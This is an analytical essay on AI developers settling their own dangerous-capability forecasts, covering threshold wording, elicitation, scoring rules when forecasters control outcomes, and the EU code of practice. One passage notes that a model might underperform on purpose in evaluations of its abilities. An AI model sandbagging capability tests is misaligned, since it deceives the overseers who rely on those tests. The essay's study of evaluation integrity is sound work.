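# When AI developers run the tests that settle their own capability forecasts

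## How a developer comes to settle its own forecast

Companies that build the most capable AI models forecast when those models will be able to help someone cause mass harm, for instance by guiding a person without specialist training through making a biological weapon. Governments and other companies can use these forecasts to estimate how long they have to prepare. But the developer usually also defines the dangerous ability, chooses the test for it, runs the test and announces what the result means. A developer's good forecasting record may therefore reflect its control over the outcome as much as its foresight.

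The forecasts refer to developers' published commitments, known as frontier safety policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer says its model would need stronger safeguards.

In an invented case, a developer announces in January that its next model has a 20% chance of passing the biology threshold within a year. Under the developer's policy, a model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use a biological weapon. Nobody can observe this directly without letting novices build weapons, so the developer relies on a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. Staff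 write 200 questions about laboratory steps that beginners tend to get wrong, and they set a pass mark of 60%, the score that will count as evidence that the model has reached the threshold. The model finishes training in October, and a team spends three weeks on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task) to bring out the model's full ability in the test. Their best score is 57%. Two executives read the results and decide that the model has not reached the threshold. The developer announces this decision in December in the system card, a report published with the model that includes the safety test results.

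The executives' decision is the forecast's resolution, the ruling after the fact on whether the event happened. The answer is no, and 20% next to a "no" looks like decent forecasting under any of the usual scoring formulas. Yet this was a self-resolved forecast, one whose resolution depends on choices made by the forecaster. With the score three points short of the pass mark, many of those choices could have changed the answer, or what outsiders learned of it:

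- Wording the threshold: if the policy covered making a weapon but not using it, a less capable model would qualify.
- Choosing the proxy test: the staff wrote an exam, and a trial with novices at a laboratory bench might have come out differently.
- Setting the pass mark: at 55%, the same score is a pass.
- Spending on elicitation: another month of work might have added five points.
- Picking the model version: the team tested the version trained to refuse dangerous requests, which left some questions unanswered that an earlier version would have attempted.
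- Timing the test: a stronger version, ready in February, falls outside the forecast's year.
- Interpreting a borderline result: the executives could have decided that 57% was too close to rule the threshold out.
- Publishing: if the system card gives the verdict without the score, no reader learns how close it was.

AI developers define their own capability thresholds, and their definitions differ. OpenAI's "High" biology threshold, as *Common Elements* quotes it, covers a model that helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent at the time required help with deploying the weapon as well as obtaining it, and named no baseline year. Microsoft counted meaningful help to a medium-skilled person as "High" and kept "Critical" for a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled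 one. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the definitions.

The wording of a threshold can also change after someone has made a forecast. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced in April 2025 that the company would reduce its levels to two and handle persuasion outside the framework, so any earlier forecast about a persuasion threshold no longer referred to anything in the framework. Anthropic (2026), in its public log of policy changes, describes clarifying its threshold for automated AI research, which was written in terms of doubling the rate of progress. Readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling progress in AI capabilities or merely doubling researchers' productivity, and the company settled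 on the former. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress, so a forecast made under the old text could have resolved either way.

A developer may not know which test will settle its forecast. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework also sets thresholds without detailing the tests. A developer can therefore choose the proxy and the pass mark after making the forecast, and possibly after seeing some early scores. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy and makes judgment calls on how to interpret it, then make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

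### What a test result takes for granted

Even a developer with no stake in the answer would have to make several assumptions to get from a test score to a verdict. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who both worked at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out these assumptions in *Declare and Justify*. They argue that evaluators of an existing model assume that they have thought of every way it could cause harm, that its performance on proxy tasks tracks its performance on the dangerous ones, and that they have elicited its full ability.

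A failed proxy test rules out a dangerous ability only if any model with that ability would also pass the test. Barnett and Thiergart ask for this, and they warn that one unanticipated path to the dangerous outcome is enough for the condition to fail. A passed test establishes the ability only if every model that passes has it. The exam in the invented case hardly meets that second condition, since a model can know the theory and still fail to get a beginner through the work. Somebody therefore has to make a judgment whether the score is 57% or 75%, because neither result would prove the answer.

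Elicitation can change the score substantially. Suppose a model answers each question correctly three times in ten, so that it scores about 30% with one attempt per question. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the model's score rises to match if the attempts are independent and the tester can pick out the right answer. Evaluators call this best-of-N sampling. Real attempts are not independent, and the gain is usually smaller, but the same model can still score above or below a 60% pass mark depending on how many attempts the developer allows. No number of attempts is neutral, because ten candidate answers help a patient group that can check them far more than a novice who cannot tell a good protocol from a bad one.

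Barnett and Thiergart think that when the risk is misuse by people, evaluators may be able to justify a claim that they have adequately elicited a model's capabilities, particularly if they can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training. They see no current way to justify that claim when the risk is harm the model might cause on its own, because evaluators would then need to get close to the model's true limit, and the model might underperform on purpose.

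Forecasts of future models need further assumptions. Developers watch for precursor abilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors are necessary for the dangerous abilities, and if the gap between the two is wide enough for developers to test a model in between. Forecasters must also track every input that improves models, including data, algorithms and computing power, and know how those inputs affect abilities. Barnett and Thiergart quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the prediction of a model's capabilities before training "a fun guessing game". They accept that a good track record could justify some trust in a forecaster, but wrote in 2024 that no such records existed, and that there might be too few generations of models before the dangerous ones to build any.

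They propose that regulators make developers publish and justify these assumptions, let third-party experts review the justifications, and halt development where the justifications fall short. They also say that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop much of frontier development. The list of assumptions is useful even to someone who rejects the rule, because it shows that overlooked routes to harm and weak elicitation both make a "no" answer more likely, so a developer who forecasts a low probability and then tests lightly will tend to look accurate.

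### Error, motivated judgment and manipulation

Suppose the hypothetical model could have scored 70%. The system card would show the same 57% in each of three cases. An executive might have wanted the forecast to resolve "no" and told the team to stop testing early, which would be deliberate manipulation. The team might have had no intention of deceiving anyone, but stopped looking for a higher score because it welcomed the 57%, when it would have continued if a low score had been embarrassing. That would be motivated judgment, and the people doing it may sincerely deny it. Or the team might have made an honest error, using a poor prompt without noticing.

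Anthropic's log is a rare record of actual lapses. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, the company reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling or prompting the model to reason step by step. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered stronger. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold scaling buffer that the policy mentioned as a safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It began to track gaps in elicitation and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, reasoning that rushing makes elicitation worse.

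This looks like an honest mistake, and a company intent on manipulation would have had little reason to publish it. Still, Anthropic itself judged that its shortfall was harmless, and a longer testing interval benefits a developer whether or not it improves the tests. To distinguish honest error from manipulation, an outsider would want to see the abandoned runs, the earlier drafts of the pass mark and the messages about when to stop, none of which developers normally publish. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its risk reports to protect trade secrets, privacy and public safety, among other things, and commits it to disclosing that each redaction exists. Public safety is a serious concern in biology, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone make a weapon.

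Borderline results are even harder for outsiders to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Six months later OpenAI made the opposite choice about an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of internal tests, along with expert assessments, the company could not rule out its "Critical" level for cyberattack, and that it tightened its controls for that reason without showing that the model was past the threshold. The models and dangers differed, so the contrast does not show that either company acted wrongly. But each developer decided for itself how to handle doubt, and a forecast about either model could have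 depended on that decision.

### Who gains from a yes

Developers may lean towards "no" because a "yes" commits them to burdensome safeguards. OpenAI's Astra announcement gives examples: isolated testing environments, restricted network access, more protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), monitoring of every application in which the model acts as an agent, and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI would have avoided most of these measures, at least for a while, if the answer had been "no".

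But a "yes" can also benefit a company. It lets the company show that it takes danger seriously and acts before anyone forces it to, and it lets the company present its product to customers and investors as extraordinarily powerful. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". He wrote this while OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock-market listings. Marcus is harsher in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he sees a routine of "scare, hype, release" that goes back to OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 in 2019.

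Neither commentator shows that a company slanted a test result. The pattern Marcus describes also fits a developer that finds a danger, builds safeguards and then releases the model, so the sequence alone does not establish the motive. But the two do show that a "yes" is not necessarily an admission against the company's interest. If companies were biased only toward "no", a reader of a forecasting record could correct for it fairly easily by discounting each "no" a little and accepting each "yes". With pressure in both directions, the reader does not know which way to adjust, and the right adjustment may differ between a company about to launch a product and the same company about to raise money.

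### The case for testing in-house

Developers have good reasons to run these tests themselves. They often have the model months before anyone else, and they have the versions that matter most for a worst-case test, including those without safety training. Their staff also know how to get the most out of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes evaluations of such models as costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving outsiders that access but acknowledges that doing so adds a security burden. In biology, the test questions, the model's answers and the experts' marking can all be hazardous, so each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who want developers to publish their assumptions, make an exception for anything that would alert attackers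 to a new method.

It is also unclear who would do the job better. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies cannot credibly assess their own products, however careful and open they are, for the same reason that they cannot audit their own accounts. The paper adds that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the criteria, but it offers its own method to fill that gap, so it too has an interest in the diagnosis. Outside evaluators also have conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that people stay out of a company's evaluation if they or their immediate family hold shares in it, and that evaluators not sell advice to the companies they assess. Political and ideological conflicts are harder to handle, and the paper calls for more research on how to gauge them. An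 evaluator whose reputation rests on warnings about AI may have an interest in settling a forecast as "yes".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach that draws on industry expertise and has someone independent check the industry's safety claims. It also notes that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, which means the checker has no settled method to use.

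The developer's arguments from access, skill and secrecy are strongest on who should run the test. They have much less to do with who writes the threshold, sets the pass mark, or rules on a score of 57%. A company could do the laboratory-style work itself and give the full results to a small, vetted outside group for the decision. Few people should read hazardous information, but they need not all be employees. Anthropic partly endorses this approach in its own policy, writing in its recommendations for the whole industry that the best arrangement is probably one in which third parties determine whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

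## What happens to a scoring rule when the forecaster controls the outcome

The usual formulas for scoring forecasts come from fields such as meteorology, where the forecaster cannot change what happens. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a formula that would give forecasters at the US Weather Bureau no reason to misstate what they believed. He complained that under other methods a forecaster often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather, and ended up "playing the system".

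The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. (Brier's own version also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, so his figures are twice as large.)

Suppose the event has a true probability p and the forecaster states a probability q. The expected score is:

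p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A weather forecaster chooses q but cannot affect p. The forecaster therefore can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

The proof fails if the forecaster can also change p, because the forecaster can then change the first term. That term is largest, at 0.25, when the event has a 50% chance of happening, and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The early theorists knew they were excluding this case. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

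### A better score for a worse forecast

Suppose a developer's next model has a 0.6 chance of crossing a capability threshold, and the developer can report a share m of real crossings as non-crossings. It might do so by stopping elicitation early, or through other choices about how to test the model and judge the results. The public then sees a reported crossing with probability 0.6 × (1 − m), and the developer gets its best expected score by forecasting that number.

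| Share of crossings suppressed (m) | Chance of a reported crossing, and best forecast | Expected Brier score against the reported outcome | Expected Brier score against the real outcome | Chance that a model reported as "not crossed" has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |

The published score improves from 0.24 to 0.21 to a perfect 0, but if someone could score the same forecasts against what the models can really do, the result would get worse at each step. A calibration check, which tests whether events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, would not reveal the problem either. Across a hundred such models, a developer that suppresses half the crossings forecasts 30% each time and reports about thirty crossings, although about sixty models have crossed. In the bottom row, the reports contain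 no information. After hearing "no", a reader who knew what the developer was doing would still put the chance of a crossing at 60%, while one who trusted the developer would put it at zero.

A little suppression makes the expected score worse. If the developer hides one crossing in six, the chance of a reported crossing is exactly 0.5, the hardest probability to forecast, and the expected score rises to 0.25. In this example the developer gains only if it suppresses more than a third of crossings and allows for this in its forecast. A team that sincerely forecasts 60% and then, through wishful testing, misses half the crossings can expect a score of 0.30, worse than if it had tested properly. A run of forecasts that are too high may therefore be a sign of motivated judgment, although overconfidence about the pace of progress would look the same.

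Another proper scoring rule would not solve the problem. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, sets out the standard theorem that these rules all come from convex functions. If a higher score is better, the forecaster's best expected score is a convex function of the event's true probability, so it is highest at a probability of 0 or 1. A forecaster who can choose the probability as well as the forecast will therefore do best by making the event impossible or certain, whether the rule is Brier's or logarithmic.

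### The temptation after the forecast, and what an audit must cost

A developer may have had no plan to suppress anything when it made its forecast. Suppose it forecast a 10% chance of crossing a capability threshold, and its testers come back with a borderline result that a fair reader would call a crossing. Its penalty under the scoring rule is 0.81 if it reports "yes" and 0.01 if it reports "no", so reporting "no" reduces the penalty by 0.80.

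For a forecast q, the gain from turning a "yes" into a "no" is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q. The gain is 0.20 for a forecast of 40% and zero for a forecast of 50%. Above 50% it is negative, so the temptation is to turn a "no" into a "yes" instead. The temptation is strongest for forecasts close to 0 or 1, which Brier wrote are generally the most useful.

An audit can deter the flip if the expected punishment is at least as large as the gain:

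audit chance × detection chance × penalty ≥ 0.80

If an auditor examines one resolution in five and detects every flip among them, the penalty must be at least 4, which is four times the worst possible Brier score on a single forecast. If the auditor would detect only a quarter of the flips among the resolutions it examines, the penalty must be at least 16. Low detection rates are plausible because developers rarely publish the evidence that would show they stopped a test early.

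The penalty in this formula covers everything the developer loses when caught, including the worse score it gets once the auditor corrects the answer. The correction alone worsens its score by 0.80, so an audit with no further penalty deters flipping only if it is certain to happen and to succeed.

Accuracy is also unlikely to be the developer's main concern. A "no" can spare it months of work on safeguards. If that is worth as much to the company as 10 Brier points, the gain from flipping is 10.80, and the penalty needed to deter it under a one-in-five audit rises to 54. When auditors cannot reliably distinguish manipulation from error, very large penalties can also discourage companies from disclosing mistakes. Anthropic volunteered its elicitation lapses in 2024, but a company facing a ruinous fine for the same admission would probably not have made it.

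### Forecasters who act on the outcome

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem mostly through prediction markets, in which people bet on an event and the price serves as its probability. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das distinguish manipulating the price, as when a trader buys heavily to make a candidate look popular, from manipulating the outcome, as when a software engineer bets on a late release and then works slowly. The second kind is closer to a developer running its own test.

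An earlier version of their model appears in Chakraborty and Das (2014), *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*. Two traders, Alice and Bob, each receive a private hint, 0 or 1, about some underlying fact. The price starts at 0.5. Alice moves it first, and then Bob may move it, though there is a known chance that he will not trade. A proper scoring rule pays each trader according to how much their move improved the forecast. After the trading, both vote 0 or 1, and the outcome is the average of their votes. Bob votes according to his hint if he has not traded. Otherwise both vote however pays them most.

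Once Alice has raised the price above 0.5, she always earns more by voting 1, whatever her hint was. Bob can see this, so once he chooses his own vote he knows the outcome and can move the price exactly there. Under the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score turned into a reward, he earns the squared distance between Alice's price and the outcome. If she left the price at 0.6, voting 1 makes the outcome 1 and earns him 0.16, while voting 0 makes it 0.5 and earns him 0.01. If she left it at 0.9, the two rewards swap, so he votes 0. Whatever his hint was, he switches from voting 1 to voting 0 when Alice's price passes 0.75 under the quadratic rule, 0.80 under a logarithmic rule and about 0.73 under the spherical rule.

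Alice's strategy depends on how likely Bob is to trade. If he will probably trade, she sets the price at the switching point, he moves it the rest of the way, and they vote together. Under the quadratic rule, she earns about 0.19 and he earns about 0.06. Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although Alice and Bob never have to speak to each other. The final price forecasts the vote perfectly, but all it reveals about the hints is which one Alice thought Bob was more likely to have.

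If Bob probably won't trade, Alice has to predict his honest vote, and her price becomes informative. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that his hint is 1. If he were certain not to trade, she would set the price at 0.875, the average of her own vote, which is sure to be 1, and the 0.75 she expects from his. But in this example she prefers to forecast honestly only if the chance that he won't trade is above about 95%, and even then she votes to match her trade.

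The model has only two players, who have equal power and no interests beyond the market. An AI developer often has more than half the control over a verdict, and has much more at stake than a forecasting score. Still, the result is a reason to want at least one resolver who gains nothing from the forecast being right, and it suggests that even a small chance of such a gain can make the arrangement fail. Giving an outsider half the decision would make the forecast more informative, but it would not make the developer decide its own half more honestly.

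### Paying for the right outcome

Another approach is to change the payments so that forecasters don't profit from harmful actions. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a scoring system "principal-aligned" if it gives forecasters no reason to act against the interests of the principal, the person who commissioned the forecast. Without this property, a market on terrorist attacks might reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch might reward sabotage. They identify all the principal-aligned proper scoring rules and show that, with n forecasters, the principal may in the worst case have to pay more than under a system without this protection, by a factor that grows in proportion to n.

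In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) describe a case with one worker and one manager. The manager forecasts when a task will be finished, using what the worker tells her, and the worker decides how fast to go. Suppose the manager's score falls with the square of her error, and the worker's score is twice the forecast minus the actual time. The worker then has a reason to finish quickly, since each extra day lowers the worker's score by a point. But if the job needs ten days, the two can agree that the manager will forecast fifteen days and the worker will take fifteen. The manager's forecast is then perfect, and the worker gets 15 points instead of the 10 they would get if the job were forecast to take ten days and finished in ten.

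To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues add a term to the scores that depends only on the actual finishing time and falls steeply enough as that time increases to outweigh any gain from going slowly. The forecast does not affect this term, so an honest forecast still scores best.

The same idea could be applied to a capability forecast by adding a bonus of one point for every reported crossing. This would remove the reason to suppress a crossing, because a developer can gain at most 1 − 2q by changing a "yes" to a "no", and that is never more than 1. But Bacon and colleagues assume a worker can claim to have finished a task only when it really is finished. A developer can say "yes" without showing that a crossing happened, because precautionary classification, the course OpenAI took with Astra, requires only that it be unable to rule one out. The bonus would reward the developer for using this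 classification whenever it liked, and perhaps for making a more dangerous model.

A bonus can remove both the temptation to hide a "yes" and the temptation to invent one only if the score stops rewarding accuracy. The bonus must be at least 1 − 2q to prevent hiding and at most 1 − 2q to prevent inventing, so it must be exactly 1 − 2q. The developer's score is then q² whichever answer it reports, and its best forecast is always zero. More generally, a score that favours neither answer cannot reward accuracy when the forecaster is free to choose between them. Something outside the score, such as an audit or a different resolver, has to limit that choice.

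*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) describes one such limit, from a 2017 paper by Freeman and colleagues. If each participant's spending in the forecasting stage is capped, the designer can arrange the second stage so that participants report the event truthfully. The equivalent for AI developers would be to keep the rewards for a good forecasting record small compared with the rewards for honest resolution.

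### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also influence an event because people hear it, as when a prediction of inflation leads shoppers to buy early and push up prices. A developer that announces a 60% chance of crossing a biology threshold might frighten its own managers into removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model is less capable and stays below the threshold. The forecast would score badly, even though the public would be safer. If the developer instead left the data alone and stopped testing early, the published answer would also be "no", and the forecast would get the same score.

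*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies forecasts that affect events in this way. In one version of its model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the expert's forecast. In another, an extreme forecast pulls the probability back towards 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who is forecast to win easily stay at home. Chan adds an audit, under which the expert's expected loss grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast is best when forecasts don't affect the outcome. Chan proves that no such rule makes honesty optimal in either version, however heavy the audit penalty, unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

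This happens because, as a lie gets smaller, the expected audit penalty shrinks faster than the gain from shifting the event. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the gap between the forecast and the true probability, halving the lie cuts the penalty to a quarter but the gain only to half. A small enough lie therefore always gains the expert more than the audit is expected to take away. Suppose the event drifts halfway towards the forecast, the true probability is 0.6, and the expected penalty equals the squared gap. Under the quadratic rule, Chan's formula gives a best forecast of 0.65. If the penalty is ten times as large, the best forecast is 0.605. Heavier audits bring the forecast closer to the truth but never all the way. The distortion is larger for an unlikely event. If the true probability is 0.1, the expert forecasts zero under the lighter audit and 0.08 under the heavier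 one.

A large enough penalty deters a developer from flipping an answer, as the earlier condition shows. But a flip is all or nothing, so the developer cannot make it smaller to avoid detection, whereas many other ways of influencing a test are gradual. Cutting elicitation short by one day slightly lowers the chance of a "yes", and if the chance of an auditor objecting is smaller still, the developer will gain from the cut. Many such cuts could do more damage than one flagrant reversal and be more likely to survive an audit.

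Chan proposes paying the expert a flat fee and relying entirely on the audit. The expert then gains nothing by influencing the event and avoids the penalty by telling the truth. However, the auditor needs to know roughly what the true probability was, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one. A flat fee also gives the expert little reason to work at forecasting well, beyond what the audit can enforce.

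Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for conditional forecasts. Suppose a health official predicts many Covid-19 cases, the government responds with social distancing, and few cases follow. If the government acts whenever the forecast is above 50%, and its action always works, no single forecast can be right. The official can still be right by making separate forecasts of many cases without distancing and few with it. This works if the condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome. Even then, ordinary scoring rules can fail to reward honesty, and Boeken and colleagues set out further conditions under which a suitable rule exists.

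A developer could use the same approach by forecasting its model's result on a named test, with a stated number of attempts and a fixed period of elicitation. This would remove several ways of influencing the result, although staff could still do the elicitation badly.

Their other proposal is to score only the gap between the forecast and the probability that the forecast brings about. This keeps (q − p)² in the Brier formula and drops p(1 − p), the term that rewards a forecaster for making events predictable. But p cannot be observed, and an unbiased estimate of (q − p)² requires at least two independent yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability. Rain forecasting comes close to meeting this condition, but a particular model reaches a threshold once or not at all.

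Even a forecaster who cannot influence the event may care what others do with the forecast. Wüthrich and colleagues give the example of a climate scientist with ties to a construction company, who may exaggerate hurricane risk so that the city builds flood barriers. They prove that no finite budget for rewarding accuracy can guarantee the decision the city would have made with honest advice. The unavoidable error grows with the ratio of the experts' outside interests to that budget. This suggests that forecasting prizes would do little to keep AI companies honest, since the prizes would be tiny next to the value of a product launch.

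### Managers who forecast their own earnings

All of these results assume that people calculate their best move and make it. Company managers offer some evidence of what real forecasters do, because many of them publish earnings forecasts and then oversee the accounts that settle them. They have some legitimate discretion over those accounts, mainly through accruals, which are entries that record income or costs before or after the cash changes hands. For example, a manager who expects fewer customers to default can set aside less for bad debts, which raises this year's profit.

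In *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management*, Kasznik (1999) studied companies whose managers had issued annual earnings forecasts. He expected managers to adjust reported earnings towards their forecasts, because after a miss investors could sue and managers could lose their reputation for accuracy. He also expected them to adjust more when errors would do more harm, and thought an overestimate was likely to do more harm than an underestimate. He looked for abnormal accruals, the part of accruals that a company's ordinary business does not seem to explain. As Call, Chen and colleagues (2013) summarise the result in *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*, companies whose earnings fell below their own forecasts had made accounting choices that increased income.

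That is the direction the theory predicts. A manager about to miss a promised number resembles a developer that forecast a 10% chance of "yes" and now has a borderline "yes" result. But an abnormal accrual is a statistical estimate, and a company having a bad year may have unusual accounts for reasons unrelated to its forecast.

Call and colleagues studied quarterly forecasts issued in the ninety days before the quarter ended. Companies that issue these forecasts differ from companies that don't, so the researchers matched each forecasting company with a similar one that didn't forecast, using characteristics such as size, profitability, the number of analysts following it and how predictable its earnings were. They measured abnormal accruals and discretionary revenues, a similar estimate based on sales. On both measures, forecasting companies showed less manipulation than their matches,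 and regular forecasters showed less than occasional ones. Among companies about to raise money from investors, which have a strong motive to inflate their earnings, forecasting either made no difference or was associated with less manipulation.

The researchers also briefly checked companies that issued only annual forecasts, the kind Kasznik had studied. These companies' abnormal accruals were no different in overall size from those of matched companies without forecasts. This does not overturn Kasznik's finding, because he studied the direction in which managers adjust earnings when they are about to miss a forecast, while the later check compared the average amount of manipulation. Managers could inflate earnings in the years when they fall short and still have unremarkable accruals on average across the whole sample.

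Call and colleagues offer two explanations for the quarterly result. Forecasts bring investors' expectations closer to what managers already know, which leaves less of a gap to close, and they give shareholders a figure to check the accounts against. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal report in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* that, after the accounting scandals, managers relied less on accruals that raised income and more on guiding expectations, which fits the first explanation. A developer can similarly revise its forecast shortly before the test results come out. The final forecast then looks accurate but is of little use to anyone who had to plan a year ahead.

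Managers can also change the business itself. Call and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang, which found that companies giving frequent guidance invested significantly less in research and development than companies giving it occasionally. But Call and colleagues' own check suggested that forecasting companies did less of this kind of manipulation.

It is hard to argue from the earnings evidence that publishing forecasts corrupts reporting in general. The danger seems concentrated in cases where a forecaster is about to be wrong. In those cases it may be greater for capability tests than for company accounts, which have to follow shared standards, pass an outside audit, and can eventually be checked against the cash received. A developer's judgment that 57% falls short of a threshold faces no comparable check. The companies in the quarterly study had also chosen to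 forecast and could stop. Call and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of companies giving quarterly guidance fell from 75% in 2003 to 27% in 2007, and they caution that their own results do not apply to companies that a regulator requires to forecast.

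## The European duty to forecast the next risk tier

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk". Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not mention forecasts. The duty to forecast comes from a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the publication date as 10 July 2025 and lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the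 safety and security chapter, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the forecasting duty in Measure 1.1. Each company that signs the code writes a safety framework that divides the major risks into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. For every risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Once a model is on the market, the company must also use its "best efforts" to gather information that would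 improve the estimate.

Suppose the developer in the earlier invented case has reached tier 1 for biology and writes that it expects to reach tier 2 in nine to eighteen months. The forecast is about when the company will have such a model, whether or not it sells it. But the chapter does not require a full risk assessment until shortly before a model goes on the market. During development, the company runs lighter tests at times it chooses, and these need not meet the chapter's standards for rigorous evaluation. A model could reach tier 2 in March and get its first thorough test in September, and the chapter does not specify which date should be used to judge the forecast.

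### Who decides whether a model has crossed

The developer controls most of the steps between making the estimate and finding out whether it was right.

| Step | Who controls it | What the chapter demands |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the tiers | The developer | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached |
| Testing the model | The developer, usually with outside evaluators as well | Rigorous, reproducible tests and state-of-the-art elicitation |
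| Judging whether the risk is acceptable | The developer | A comparison with the tiers, including a safety margin |
| Writing the Model Report for the regulator | The developer | Results, methods, sample outputs and reasons for going ahead |
| Comparing old estimates with what happened | Nobody | Nothing |

Because developers define their own tiers, a developer can look accurate by setting the next tier so far above its current models that a forecast of "not within three years" is almost sure to be correct. The regulator could object, since the tiers have to be appropriate to the risk and the company has to justify them, but the chapter gives no common scale for comparing one company's tier 2 with another's.

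The rules on testing give companies less discretion. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. Testers should also have access to the model version with the fewest safety restrictions, and enough time, with at least 20 business days suggested for most tests. A company that followed these rules would avoid basic lapses like those Anthropic reported in 2024 and find it harder to stop testing early without breaking a commitment.

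The Code also separates some roles inside the company, so the executive who monitors risk management must not run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules and provides a checklist for dividing the responsibilities. Under the Code, a head of product would not oversee the assessment of their own product, but whoever did would still work for the same company.

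### What outsiders can check

Signatories must have independent outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. Samwald and colleagues define evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control.

A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has been through the process or was on the market before the chapter came out. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on light benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception is reasonable because such models are the least likely to have reached a new tier, but the developer decides whether it applies. The second case is when the company searches early for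 a qualified evaluator and fails to find one, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

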